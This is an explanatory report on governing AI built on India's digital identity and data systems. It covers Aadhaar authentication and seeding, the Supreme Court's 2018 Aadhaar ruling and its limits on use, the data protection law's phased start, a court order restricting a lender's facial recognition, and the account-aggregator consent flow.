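# Governing AI that uses state data: lessons from India's digital identity and data systems

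## India's digital identity and data systems

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies build services. India's is the best-known example. Since about 2010, its public agencies have given almost every resident an identity number, joined nearly 700 banks in one payment network, and opened several channels through which institutions share documents and records. More than a billion people use these systems, most of which India built before it had a general privacy law. The government now wants to use them, along with the data that public bodies hold, for artificial intelligence. Judging such a use requires knowing which database holds what, who can query it, and what record a query creates.

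The economist Diane Coyle and two co-authors argue in a paper for the International Monetary Fund that finance ministries should treat digital identity and data systems like roads or power grids, according to Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says*. The comparison fits the economics, since most of the value comes from what other people build on top of these systems. It fits privacy less well, because the operators keep records of use, whereas nobody keeps a list of everyone who has driven down an ordinary road.

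### The parts and how they connect

Aadhaar, the identity layer, is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body, links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and face photograph. At enrolment, an operator records the person's name, address, date of birth and gender and captures the biometrics. UIDAI then compares those biometrics with the ones it already holds, to avoid issuing anyone two numbers. It stores the records in a central database, the Central Identities Data Repository. By March 2026 UIDAI had issued more than 1.44 billion numbers, including those of people who have since died.

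The payment layer is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts, usually by phone. Biometric Update put UPI's January 2026 volume at 21.7 billion transactions, worth 28.33 trillion rupees, across 691 banks. *Implementation of Secure Authentication Technologies for Digital Financial Services*, from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes other ways Aadhaar is used in payments. A customer can approve a bank transaction with a fingerprint, which the bank passes to UIDAI through the National Payments Corporation of India, which also runs UPI. A department paying wages, scholarships or pensions can send its bank a file that identifies each person by Aadhaar number instead of account number, with a scheme reference and an amount.

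Several systems hold or transfer people's records. DigiLocker, a document wallet launched in 2015, had 676 million users in March 2026, and public bodies had issued more than 9.5 billion documents through it. Account aggregators are intermediaries that transfer a person's financial records, for example from a bank to a lender, once the person has approved a consent artefact. This is a signed, machine-readable record of what may be shared, with whom, for what purpose and for how long. Each sector also has its own databases, covering ration cards, pensions, land, school records and health. IIM Bangalore's *Report on the State of Digital Public Infrastructure in India 2025* (2025) contrasts finance, where these systems are mature, with health, where the government has set up registries of patients, professionals and facilities but many hospitals have yet to connect. Protean eGov Technologies,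 a company that builds such platforms, commissioned the report, which is a reason to discount its praise for the model somewhat. Its finding that health care lags behind is probably more reliable.

No single database holds everything about everyone. Aadhaar's repository, for example, doesn't contain ration entitlements or bank balances. Systems are connected by the requests they send each other and by the same Aadhaar number appearing in many places.

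Aadhaar authentication is growing quickly. UIDAI handled 27.07 billion authentications in the year to March 2025, or about 74 million a day. Its chairman, Neelkantha Mishra, told a conference that the figure had reached around 100 million a day by September 2026 and that UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million. More than 600 entities now use the service. *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Mishra wants Aadhaar to become "the infrastructure that no one notices". This is a reasonable engineering goal, but it complicates accountability, because people who do not notice a check are unlikely to ask who logged it.

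### One request from a ration shop

The Public Distribution System, India's subsidised food programme, is an example of these systems in use. It reaches about 800 million people through some 551,000 fair price shops. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee found that nearly all of the shops had an electronic point-of-sale machine, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. In March 2026 ETV Bharat reported that the programme distributed 98.75 per cent of the grain after some form of digital authentication.

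Suppose a woman comes to collect her family's rice. The shopkeeper enters the ration card number, and the machine fetches the card from a server that the state government runs. She picks out her own name from the members of the household and puts a finger on the scanner. What happens next follows a fixed path, laid down in UIDAI's *Operation Model*:

1. The machine encrypts her fingerprint, at the moment of capture, together with her Aadhaar number.
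2. The package goes to the server of the "requesting entity", the organisation that has UIDAI's permission to ask. Here that is the state's food department or an agency acting for it.
3. That server checks the package and forwards it through an authentication service agency, which maintains the secure connection to UIDAI.
4. UIDAI looks up the one record stored under her number, compares the fingerprints, and returns a digitally signed Yes or No.
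5. The answer travels back to the shop. If it is Yes, the shopkeeper weighs out the rice and the state's server records the sale.

Government departments do not have to build this chain themselves. They can send requests through the connection of the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, once they have signed an agreement and supplied their server's location and network address, according to the agency's magazine, Informatics. Commercial organisations cannot use this connection.

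*Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Haryana* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) studied the system in one northern state with about two million ration cards. It found that UIDAI's central system answered more than 98 per cent of successful requests within two seconds, a figure that excludes failed requests. The main problem was the state's own server, which the shops' machines often could not reach in June 2018, particularly on busy days. Most people came in the second half of the month, so the outages happened when the queues were longest.

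The transaction leaves records in several places, and the rules for each differ. The security rules in UIDAI's *Requesting Entities* prohibit anyone from keeping biometrics captured for authentication in permanent storage, so the fingerprint should leave no record outside UIDAI. If the connection is down, the requesting side may hold the encrypted package for up to 24 hours. The requesting entity must log the response and the "meta data" (the technical details of the request) for audit.

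UIDAI keeps its own record of each authentication transaction for six months and must then delete it, unless a High Court judge has ordered otherwise or a dispute is pending. *Section 27 in Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Regulations, 2021* (Indian Kanoon, 2021) sets this rule and also lets UIDAI set up research on aggregated and anonymised transaction data. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier five-year archiving period in its 2018 Aadhaar judgment, according to the national auditor's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (CAG).

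The six-month limit applies only to UIDAI. The state's server holds an arguably more revealing log, a record of which household collected its grain, from which shop and when. A researcher or police officer tracking a family's habits would learn more from that log than from UIDAI's list of Yes and No answers.

Some checks now bypass the central database. Under UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2025), a person can carry a signed credential in a phone app and show all or part of it, for example a date of birth without an address. The checker can also compare the person's live face with the photograph stored in the app. Organisations that want to check these credentials through the app must register with UIDAI. Because these checks send no request to the database, UIDAI gets no authentication record of them, though the checking organisation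 has logs to look after.

### Authentication is not identification

When someone at a ration shop gives her Aadhaar number and fingerprint, UIDAI compares the fingerprint with the one record stored under that number. This is called authentication. Every request must include the Aadhaar number so that the check is, in UIDAI's words, "always reduced to a 1:1 match". In an identification search, the searcher has a face or a fingerprint but no name, and compares it with every record in a database to find out whose it is.

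The difference between checking a person against one record and searching a whole database affects errors as well as privacy. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, an impostor who tries a stranger's number in a one-to-one check has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. Searching 1.44 billion records with the same software will return about 1,440 wrong people, and perhaps the right one. Real systems reduce that number by combining ten fingerprints and two iris scans, but this isn't possible with only a blurred face from a street camera.

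UIDAI compares new applicants with existing records to find duplicates at enrolment, so Aadhaar can support identification searches. The limit to one-to-one matching is a rule about the service UIDAI offers to others, and its strength depends on the law behind it.

### Seeding, or how separate databases become joinable

Seeding means adding people's Aadhaar numbers to another database. Suppose a ration list contains "Mohd. Salim, Ward 4" and a pension list contains "Mohammed Saleem, Station Road". A clerk comparing the two would have to guess whether they are the same man. If both lists also hold his Aadhaar number, a single query, called a join, can match his records and those of everyone else on both lists. Where there is no shared number, or the number is in doubt, officials can use entity resolution, software that matches people's records by comparing names, addresses and birth dates.

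Seeding is practically complete in the ration system, with Aadhaar numbers on 99.8 per cent of ration cards and for 99.3 per cent of beneficiaries, according to the committee's figures. Officials first sought to remove duplicates. Radha, Apala and colleagues (2015), in *Aadhaar enabled PDS System (AePDS)*, described how Andhra Pradesh, an early adopter, reached 98 per cent seeding and used it to remove duplicate and "bogus" cards. They worked for the agency that built the system, and they reported the savings in rupees but did not count the genuine households that lost a card by mistake.

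Each seeded record depends on a judgement that two entries describe the same person. An advisory from the central food department, DFPD, shows how officials can make this judgement for someone living outside their home state. The person gives a fingerprint at a local shop, and the shop's machine receives the match and basic personal details from UIDAI. A government service sends the details to the home state, where staff compare them with the ration card and may see a matching percentage on screen. The procedure is sensible, but an error rate of one in a thousand across nearly 800 million beneficiaries would attach the wrong number to almost 800,000 people, and every later join would repeat the mistake.

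UIDAI tells organisations never to use the Aadhaar number as a "domain specific identifier", meaning that ration cards and pension files should each have their own numbers. The rule is useful because it keeps the Aadhaar number from becoming the standard reference number on every file, but it does little to stop someone from joining two databases that both contain it.

### What AI does with the data

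Training a model on state data, running a model over that data, and delivering an AI service through the infrastructure need different safeguards, but public discussion tends to conflate them.

To train a model, a developer runs a learning algorithm on many records, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training uses the data for a new purpose even if no decision about any individual follows, and deleting a record from the dataset afterwards does not remove its influence from the trained model. Gateway House's *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026) stresses that passing through public infrastructure does not by itself make data open for AI development. If the data is personal, the developer needs a lawful basis for the new use. The government has set up AIKosh, a platform that offers datasets and models to developers.

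Running a model over the data raises different concerns because the output is about named people. The clearest current case is NIRMAL, which the government announced in May 2026 as part of a food programme package costing 255 billion rupees over five years. The slides in PIB's *Cabinet briefing* (2026) describe an "AI-driven real-time" registry of ration beneficiaries with live links to other ministries. Such a registry depends on seeding and entity resolution, and its output affects whether a household is entitled to food. The slides promise accurate identification of eligible people but give no error rate. UIDAI also runs models to detect fraud and to check whether the finger or face in front of a scanner is live. A mistake by these models may turn away a genuine person at the counter, but it does not remove anyone from a list.

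An AI service uses the infrastructure to do something for a person. ASHA, announced in the same package, is a multilingual assistant that will take complaints about rations by telephone, WhatsApp and chatbot, with capacity for 300,000 interactions a day. The underlying model may not have been trained on state data, but to be of much use ASHA will need to look up the caller's ration record. It will also create a new store of complaints, some of them about identifiable shopkeepers. If officials later used those conversations to improve the model, they would need to settle the legal basis again, because the service would have become a source of training data. The third module in the package, SAKSHAM, tracks vehicles and forecasts demand for grain. Like plenty of other public-sector AI, it uses very little personal data.

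Gateway House adopts two labels that researchers use for the relationship between AI and digital public infrastructure (DPI). "AI for DPI" means using AI to improve the public systems, as NIRMAL and ASHA are meant to do. "DPI for AI" means using the public systems to help build AI, by supplying data, common standards or a way to reach users. Training on public records is DPI for AI, while services can fall under either label. For instance, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab has proposed a personal AI agent for every Indian, which might plan an elderly woman's journey to a festival and pay her vendors over the existing networks. This would be DPI for AI because the infrastructure would support the AI product, which a private company could run.

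### When the privacy law takes effect

The general law covering these systems is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act). Parliament passed it in August 2023, but it had no practical effect for more than two years because the government had not set dates for its provisions to take effect. IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* explains that this changed when the ministry notified the accompanying Rules on 13 November 2025. The commencement notice, reproduced on the DPDP Wiki, and the Rules, which The Leaflet's *India's new Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* goes through, bring the provisions into force in stages.

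| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions and the provisions that establish the Data Protection Board, the body that will enforce the Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, intermediaries through which people give, review and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | Most duties and rights, including notice, consent, security and breach reporting, together with penalties |

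The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board in May 2026, but it had appointed nobody by 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The same day, the government announced that companies could apply to become consent managers (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). Their applications go to the Board, and Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked whether the regulator was as ready as the applicants. The minister in charge had spoken in 2025 of shortening the transition, but Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, still gave May 2027 as the start of the wider duties.

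Until then, people cannot invoke the Act against a department that puts their records to a new AI use. The constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2017, and the separate law on Aadhaar still apply.

### What it means for a safeguard to hold

A safeguard can be a statute, a court order, a technical design or an official with the power to refuse. Here, a safeguard "held" if it changed what the state or a company did, the change came in time to matter, and it lasted.

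A rule passes the test only if it changes conduct, however well it is drafted. Suppose a court orders a food department to stop cancelling ration cards on the basis of a software match. If the department carries on, the order has changed nothing. If it complies only after families have gone a year without grain, the order came too late for them. If it restarts the same matching under a new scheme two years later, the change did not last.

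A law sometimes works by discouraging officials from even proposing a search or data transfer, and proposals that are never made leave no record. Measuring a law's effect by visible changes in conduct will therefore tend to understate this deterrence.

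## Giving the system a legal basis and keeping it to its purpose

Before a government collects fingerprints from a whole population, it needs a legal basis, meaning a law that sets out who may collect the data, for what purpose and within what limits. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an agency that collects data for one purpose may not use it for another without a new legal basis. In India, UIDAI began enrolling people in 2010, but Parliament did not pass a law until 2016. The Supreme Court did not rule on that law until September 2018, when the database already held records on more than 1.1 billion people. The litigation settled which uses of the Aadhaar number are lawful, and a department or company planning an AI system on Aadhaar-linked records still has to keep within those limits.

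### Six years without a statute

The government created UIDAI through a notification dated 28 January 2009, an executive order that ministers can issue without a vote in Parliament. No statute defined what the identity number was for, and individual authorities began deciding when to demand it.

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the scheme in India's Supreme Court in 2012. On 23 September 2013 the court made an interim order, which applies until the case is decided, that "no person should suffer for not getting the Aadhaar card", even where an authority had issued a circular making the card compulsory. According to the court's final judgment, a further order told all authorities to change any form or circular that demanded the number. Some officials apparently kept demanding it. By August 2015 the case file included two contempt petitions, which ask a court to punish people for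 disobeying it.

The hearing had stalled on a preliminary question, whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy at all. The Supreme Court of India's orders of 11 August 2015 in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) & Another Versus Union of India & Others* set out the argument. The Attorney General relied on two decisions, one by eight judges in 1954 and one by six in 1963, which appeared to deny that such a right existed. Later judgments had recognised it, but they came from benches of two or three judges, and a smaller bench in India cannot overrule a larger one. The three judges hearing the case thought that reading the old decisions literally would deprive the right to liberty of its "vigour and vitality", but they sent the question to a larger bench, which took two years to answer it.

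The petitioners asked the court to stop UIDAI from collecting biometrics in the meantime. The Attorney General replied that the government had already spent a great deal of money and had issued cards to about 90 per cent of the population. That figure was almost certainly too high. According to Privacy International's *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar*, enrolment reached one billion only in April 2016, when India had roughly 1.3 billion people, so the true share eight months earlier must have been below 77 per cent. The judges let enrolment continue and imposed four conditions:

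1. The government had to publicise on radio, on television and in print that Aadhaar was not mandatory.
2. No authority could make the card a condition for benefits that a citizen was otherwise due.
3. The government could use the number only for the ration system and for distributing cooking gas.
4. UIDAI could not use the information it had gathered for anything else, unless a court directed it to do so for a criminal investigation.

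The order was a very strict form of purpose limitation, and it immediately affected at least one project. The Election Commission, which had started linking voter cards to Aadhaar numbers in March 2015 to find duplicate voters, put the work on hold. But IndiaSpend's *Host of private companies organisations shut out of Aadhaar* repeats its March 2017 finding that people needed the number for 530 welfare schemes, as well as for income-tax forms, college degrees and driving licences. By then, ministries could cite an Act of Parliament that had not been before the judges in 2015. Even so, for people who needed a pension in 2017, the promise that the card was optional had lasted less than two years.

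### The Aadhaar Act

The finance minister introduced the Aadhaar bill on 3 March 2016, and the Lok Sabha, the lower house, passed it eight days later. The government had labelled it a money bill, a category the constitution reserves for taxing, borrowing and spending from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account. The government did not have a majority in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, which can suggest changes to a money bill but cannot block it.

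Three provisions caused most of the later argument. Section 7 allowed governments to require Aadhaar from anyone claiming a subsidy, benefit or service paid for from the Consolidated Fund. Section 59 treated everything UIDAI had done since 2009 as validly done under the Act. Section 57 left the state, and any company or person, free to use the number to establish someone's identity "for any purpose", under a law or a contract. Because Section 57 permitted any purpose, the Act gave the system a legal basis without limiting its purpose, and that section alone would have made the Act's other restrictions rather easy to get around.

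### The proportionality test

In August 2017 a nine-judge bench of India's Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. The state may still intrude on it, but it must show that a law authorises the intrusion, that the law has a legitimate aim, and that the intrusion is proportionate to that aim. In 2018 the court divided the proportionality test into goal, suitability, necessity and balancing.

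To see how the test works, suppose a state wants to install face-recognition cameras in its ration shops to catch people who collect grain on someone else's card.

- **Law.** A statute has to authorise the cameras. A circular from the food department will not do.
- **Legitimate goal.** Preventing theft of subsidised food clearly qualifies.
- **Suitability.** The cameras must be capable of helping. They could catch an impostor at the counter, though they would do nothing about a lorryload of rice that never reached the shop.
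- **Necessity.** The state fails here if a less intrusive method would work equally well. The shops already have fingerprint scanners, so the food department would have to explain what those scanners miss.
- **Balancing.** Even a necessary measure fails if the harm to people is out of proportion to the benefit. A camera that records everyone in the queue, children included, is harder to defend than one that photographs the person claiming the grain.

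Governments that lose in court usually do so because no law authorises the system or because the court finds it unnecessary, and rarely because the court rejects their goal. The finding on necessity depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

### How the majority applied the test

Five judges of the Supreme Court of India decided *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* on 26 September 2018. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for himself and two others, Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed with the result in a separate opinion, and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented. The reasoning below comes from the majority.

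The majority found that the first requirement was easily met, since Parliament had passed the Aadhaar Act. It found the aim legitimate because India spent about 3 per cent of its GDP on welfare schemes and had struggled to get the benefits to the right people without a reliable way to identify them. It also found that requiring a unique number and a biometric check was rationally connected to that aim.

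The majority held that the programme was necessary because corruption in the old system showed that no less intrusive measure could achieve the same result. It added that the petitioners had failed to name one when the judges repeatedly asked. This is the weakest step in the judgment, because it made the people whose rights were at stake responsible for designing an alternative to a government programme.

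About 150 paragraphs later, the same judges took the opposite approach to a rule that required every bank customer to link their account to Aadhaar or lose access to it. They struck the rule down, holding that the government had "not discharged its burden" of explaining why linking was essential when banks already had other ways to verify customers. Welfare claimants receive something in return for their fingerprints, whereas bank customers only stood to lose access to their own money. That difference is relevant to balancing, but it does not explain why the burden of proof should differ between the two cases.

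In the balancing step, the majority relied on a description of how Aadhaar works. They said that UIDAI collects little information, does not learn the purpose or place of a transaction, and answers only Yes or No. They also said that the data stays in separate "silos", which the law forbids anyone to merge. They therefore concluded that officials could not use Aadhaar to build profiles of people, and that the intrusion was minimal. They weighed this intrusion against the rights to food, shelter and employment, and decided that enrolling poor people so that they could claim benefits empowered them.

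The petitioners also argued that biometric failures would deprive people of those benefits. UIDAI claimed 99.76 per cent accuracy, and the petitioners answered that a failure rate of 0.232 per cent was alarming with so many people enrolled. At that rate, authentication would fail for about 2.5 million of 1.1 billion people. The majority replied that abandoning Aadhaar would hurt the other 99.76 per cent, and it recorded the Attorney General's promise that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because authentication failed. The accuracy figure deserved more scrutiny, since the Supreme Court of India's own history of the programme cited a 2012 study which found that fingerprints could authenticate 98.13 per cent of the population. That would leave about 20 million of 1.1 billion people needing iris scans or another method.

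### What late review cost

Fewer than a billion people had enrolled when the judges considered an injunction in August 2015. Enrolment had passed a billion by the privacy judgment in 2017, and 1.1 billion by the time the court ruled on the Act in 2018. Each delay strengthened the government's position. In 2015 the Attorney General cited the number of cards already issued as a reason not to stop issuing them. In 2018 the majority upheld Section 59 partly because cancelling the enrolments made before the Act would mean enrolling all those people again, which it called an "unnecessary burden".

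The majority suggested that the government could ask for consent from people whom UIDAI had enrolled without a statute, and that anyone who refused could leave the scheme. But the court's numbered answers, which officials and lower courts look to first, uphold Section 59 without mentioning this remedy. The majority also acknowledged that people who needed benefits "would need Aadhaar in any case", so a right to leave was of little use to a family living on rations.

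If judges had reviewed the design in 2010, they could have asked for changes while it was still easy to change. For instance, they might have required a different number for each department, so that nobody could join a pension file to a ration file with one query. By 2018, departments had added the same number to hundreds of databases, and a court that wanted to undo this would have had to order each department to rebuild its records.

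### The dissent

Chandrachud applied the same test and found the whole Act unconstitutional. His first disagreement with the majority was about whether Parliament had validly passed it. In his view the Act was not a genuine money bill, and bypassing the Rajya Sabha by treating it as one was, as BloombergQuint's *Aadhaar* quotes him, "a fraud on the Constitution". The majority answered that Section 7, which concerns spending from the Consolidated Fund, was the core of the Act and everything else was incidental. It added that it had already struck down part of Section 57. This second argument is odd, because whether a bill qualifies as a money bill depends on what it contained when the Lok Sabha voted on it, and a court cannot change that by removing a clause two years later.

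Chandrachud accepted that delivering welfare to the right people was a legitimate aim. He disagreed with the majority on necessity, because he thought the state could achieve the aim by less intrusive means than making Aadhaar the only acceptable identification, and he put the burden of showing otherwise on the state. He also refused to trade one right for another, writing that the government had not shown that people had to give up privacy to get food.

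Justice Chandrachud and the majority disagreed most directly about whether Aadhaar would link separate data silos. People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* sets out both positions. The majority thought the threat of profiling "far-fetched". Chandrachud wrote that once officials add Aadhaar to every database, "it becomes a bridge" between them, and anyone with access can reconstruct a person's life.

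Later events support Chandrachud's dissent. The majority was right that UIDAI's own records reveal little, but the states' ration logs reveal more, and nearly every ration card now carries an Aadhaar number. NIRMAL, the planned AI-driven registry of ration beneficiaries, depends on joining such files. The majority treated a legal ban on merging silos as if it were a technical barrier. Such a ban lasts only as long as ministers want it to, because they can get around it with a new rule or scheme.

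Chandrachud also objected that the regulations gave people no robust way to give informed consent, BloombergQuint reported, and that the Act created no independent body to oversee UIDAI. He counted 252 schemes that required the number, while IndiaSpend counted 530. They may have defined a scheme differently, but by either count a poor household could not realistically avoid enrolling.

### Whether welfare savings justify the system

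The government has always argued that Aadhaar stops theft from the poor. *Aadhaar is Constitutional* (2018), UIDAI's statement on the day of the ruling, called the system a tool of empowerment for marginalised people. The best evidence for this argument is in Bhushan's opinion, which cites studies by the government, the World Bank and the Planning Commission. They found that subsidised grain was failing to reach people because the authorities could not establish who they were. Some of those people had no identity document, and Aadhaar gave them one that officials anywhere in India would accept.

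All this helps the government on aim and suitability, the steps where it faced the least resistance. But necessity requires evidence of how much Aadhaar saved compared with a less intrusive reform, such as tracking grain lorries or publishing each shop's deliveries. The majority's passage on necessity mentions past malpractice and the petitioners' silence but contains no such comparison.

A biometric check can also stop only identity fraud. It will catch a shopkeeper who invents customers or collects grain in the name of someone who has died. But if he gives a genuine customer four kilograms and records five, her fingerprint will still match, so the check will not detect the theft, and the digital record will suggest that she received everything she was owed.

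Savings figures can also mislead, because a department that cancels a card usually counts the grain it no longer supplies as money saved, whether or not the household was genuine. Unless someone counts the families who lost a card by mistake, the figure shows only that spending fell, and some of that fall may have come from people going without food. The Andhra Pradesh figures lack this count.

The savings probably justify a reliable identity check in the ration system. They are a much weaker argument for putting one number in every government database, and no argument for letting phone companies use it. The majority agreed, at least about phone companies.

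### What the 2018 judgment changed

The majority upheld the Act but narrowed it in several places.

| Subject | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | Governments could require Aadhaar under Section 7 | They still could, but only for welfare paid for from the Consolidated Fund, and not for benefits a person had earned, such as a government pension |
| Children | No right to leave the scheme at 18 | Parents must consent, the child may leave at 18, and no child may lose a benefit for lack of a number |
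| School admission and exams | Several education bodies demanded Aadhaar | They could not require it |
| Bank accounts | Customers had to link Aadhaar or lose access | The rule was unconstitutional because it was disproportionate |
| Mobile phones | A 2017 circular required companies to re-verify every subscriber through Aadhaar | The court quashed the circular, which had no law behind it and was also disproportionate |
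| UIDAI's authentication records | Six months, then five more years in an archive | Six months, unless a court or a pending dispute requires longer |
| Private companies | Any company could use Aadhaar under a contract | Contracts were no longer enough |
| Income tax | Taxpayers had to link Aadhaar to their tax number, the PAN | No change |

The majority also narrowed Section 33, which covers disclosure to the police and security agencies. The tax entry in the table is worth checking against the judgment, because some summaries misreport the ruling. People's Archive of Rural India, for example, reported that taxpayers no longer had to link their Aadhaar and tax numbers, but the majority upheld that requirement.

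The court ruled on phone linking about eighteen months after the circular. It had extended the linking deadlines in the meantime, so nobody should have lost a phone number or a bank account, but companies collected customers' Aadhaar details throughout. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have ordered phone companies to delete that data within two weeks. Privacy International quoted his passage among the ruling's gains, although the dissent was not binding.

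### Was Section 57 struck down?

Accounts differ on whether the ruling struck down Section 57, and the answer affects any company that wants to use Aadhaar. The Hindu's *Highlights of the Aadhaar verdict* (2018) reported that the bench had struck it down, but BloombergQuint pointed out at the time that the order was less clear.

The judgment's text shows that the court struck down only part of Section 57. The majority kept the words "for any purpose" but interpreted them to mean a purpose backed by a law, which courts could then review. It struck out the permission for companies and individuals to use authentication under a contract, because a contract is not a law and so cannot meet the first requirement of the proportionality test. In its discussion of the money bill, the majority said it had declared "a part of Section 57" unconstitutional. The state could therefore still use Aadhaar outside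 welfare, provided it passed a law first.

The judgment is less consistent about whether a private company could use Aadhaar if a statute allowed it. In one paragraph, which Privacy International quotes, the majority declared unconstitutional the portion of Section 57 that "enables body corporate and individual to seek authentication". That wording does not mention contracts and would bar companies altogether. The numbered answers at the end repeat the point but add "that too on the basis of a contract", which suggests that the contract was the problem. Bhushan struck down only the words about contracts. Together, these passages clearly ended private use based only on a contract with the customer, but private use under a statute remained possible, or at least arguable.

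Parliament used this opening within a year, passing a 2019 amendment that removed Section 57 and created a new route to authentication. UIDAI may now allow an organisation that meets privacy and security standards to use authentication if either an Act of Parliament permits it or the government has prescribed the purpose in the interest of the state. The amendment also allowed banks and phone companies to verify customers through Aadhaar again, as long as the customer chooses it and can use another document instead.

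This is better than the original Section 57, because a company must now satisfy UIDAI before it starts using Aadhaar and can no longer just add a line to its terms and conditions. But it limits purposes less than it appears to, because the government that promotes Aadhaar can also add permitted purposes, and can do so through rules, which are debated far less than bills. Each new purpose formally has a law behind it, so the first step of the proportionality test now rules out little. Protection therefore has to come mainly from the necessity and balancing steps, which a court will consider only if somebody sues.

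### Which limits lasted

The 2021 regulations kept the six-month limit on UIDAI's records. The judges knew that requesting entities, such as a state food department, could keep their own, more revealing logs for two years and archive them for five more, but they struck down only the record-keeping rule that governed UIDAI.

The rule that banks cannot insist on Aadhaar remained law, but at least one bank ignored it. In July 2025 the Bombay High Court ordered Yes Bank to pay 50,000 rupees, under 600 US dollars, to a company whose account it had delayed by insisting on an Aadhaar card. *Bank Cannot Delay Or Refuse To Open Account* (Vaishya, 2025) reports the court's view that no bank could demand the card after the 2018 judgment. The sum is unlikely to worry a bank, and an individual customer would usually find it easier to hand over the card than to hire a lawyer, though it is hard to know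 how many people did so.

On 9 October 2026 the Delhi High Court suspended a Delhi government order requiring public prosecutors to record their attendance with Aadhaar biometrics, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC stays order mandating Aadhaar biometrics-enabled attendance for prosecutors* (2026). The prosecutors' association argued that the order breached the constitutional guarantees of equality and personal liberty, according to Jha's *Delhi High Court stays order making Aadhaar biometric attendance mandatory*. The government would struggle to defend this use as welfare. The 2018 majority held that even a government employee's pension fell outside Section 7, because the employee had earned it, and an attendance register is less like a subsidy than a pension is. The suspension is temporary, so the government may still win.

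Judges sometimes extend the use of Aadhaar themselves. The same High Court directed the authorities to require biometric authentication from anyone registering for goods and services tax. Srivastava, in *Delhi High Court makes biometric Aadhaar authentication mandatory for GST registrations*, explains that fraudsters had been setting up fake registrations with stolen tax numbers and Aadhaar details. The reasoning is understandable, since a thief who has a copy of someone's card does not have her fingerprint. The order also shows how such a system tends to grow. Once enough offices accept the number as proof of identity, criminals have a reason to steal it, and the authorities usually respond by adding another biometric check.

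### Facial recognition at a lender's branches

The first important test of purpose limitation for AI came on 27 November 2026, again in the Delhi High Court. Dhananjay Bhole had challenged the AI-enabled facial recognition cameras that Bajaj Finance, a large non-bank lender, and two related companies used in branches and authorised dealers' shops. He complained that the cameras captured and profiled whoever came in, according to Jha in *Delhi High Court bars Bajaj Finance from using AI-facial recognition cameras*.

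Justice Jasmeet Singh allowed the companies to keep using facial recognition for the "know your customer" identity checks that financial firms must carry out. He barred them from collecting or using the images for any other purpose, and from sharing the images with anyone, including other companies in the same group. He said that matching faces with data taken from Aadhaar to profile customers raised a serious privacy question. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns* that he extended this concern to the growing use of AI and facial recognition on biometric data generally.

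The order is an unusually clear example of how to apply purpose limitation to an AI system. The judge allowed the technology for one named purpose, excluded every other use, and closed the most likely loophole by covering transfers within the corporate group. He did this about six months before the main duties in the DPDP Act take effect in May 2027. Privacy International reported that the Supreme Court had urged the government in 2018 to bring in a strong data protection law as soon as possible, but until those duties begin, someone in Bhole's position has to rely on a court.

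Enforcing the order will be difficult. A camera at a branch door captures a face before anyone knows why the person has come, so the company needs a way to avoid photographing visitors who have not agreed to a check. An outside inspector would also have to check the system's logs to confirm that it uses the images only for verification. The passage of the order that Jha quotes does not provide for inspections or require the companies to delete the images and profiles they already have.

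The order also covers only three companies, and Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC bars Bajaj firms from using AI facial recognition data* (2026) describes the limits on them. Other lenders can keep similar cameras running for now. Bhole had also asked the court to order the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates lenders, to stop all non-bank lenders from collecting facial biometrics through such cameras without express and informed consent. Singh referred that request and the challenge to Bajaj Finance's privacy policy to the two-judge bench that hears public interest cases.

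## Obtaining consent for data sharing

For bank statements and other financial records, India already has a detailed procedure for obtaining the kind of consent that Bhole wanted for facial images. The procedure is part of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a framework that lets institutions exchange a person's records once she has approved the specific transfer.

NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a discussion draft from the government's policy think tank, explained why India wanted such a system. About 92 per cent of small businesses had no access to formal credit. Many had sales and tax records that could have persuaded a lender, but no easy way to send them. A shop owner could take notarised printouts to a branch, or give her banking password to a company that would log in and copy her account data. DEPA replaced these methods with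 a standard request, which a new kind of company, the consent manager, handles on the customer's behalf. In finance, consent managers are called account aggregators, a category that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, created by regulation in 2016.

### A shopkeeper applies for a loan

Suppose Meena runs a small grocery shop and wants to borrow 100,000 rupees to buy stock before Diwali. She has no property to pledge, but most of her customers pay by UPI, so her bank statements show what she earns. She applies on a lender's app.

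1. The lender sends a request to an account aggregator, stating which records it wants, why, and for how long.
2. Meena opens the aggregator's app, reads the request, chooses which accounts to share and approves it. The lender takes no part in this step and cannot see her list of accounts.
3. The aggregator creates a consent artefact and signs it digitally, so that anyone who later alters the terms will invalidate the signature.
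4. The lender asks for the data, quoting the artefact's reference number and supplying an encryption key for this transfer.
5. Meena's bank checks that the consent is still valid, that the dates and use match, and that the aggregator is genuine.
6. The bank signs and encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator to the lender, which alone can decrypt them.

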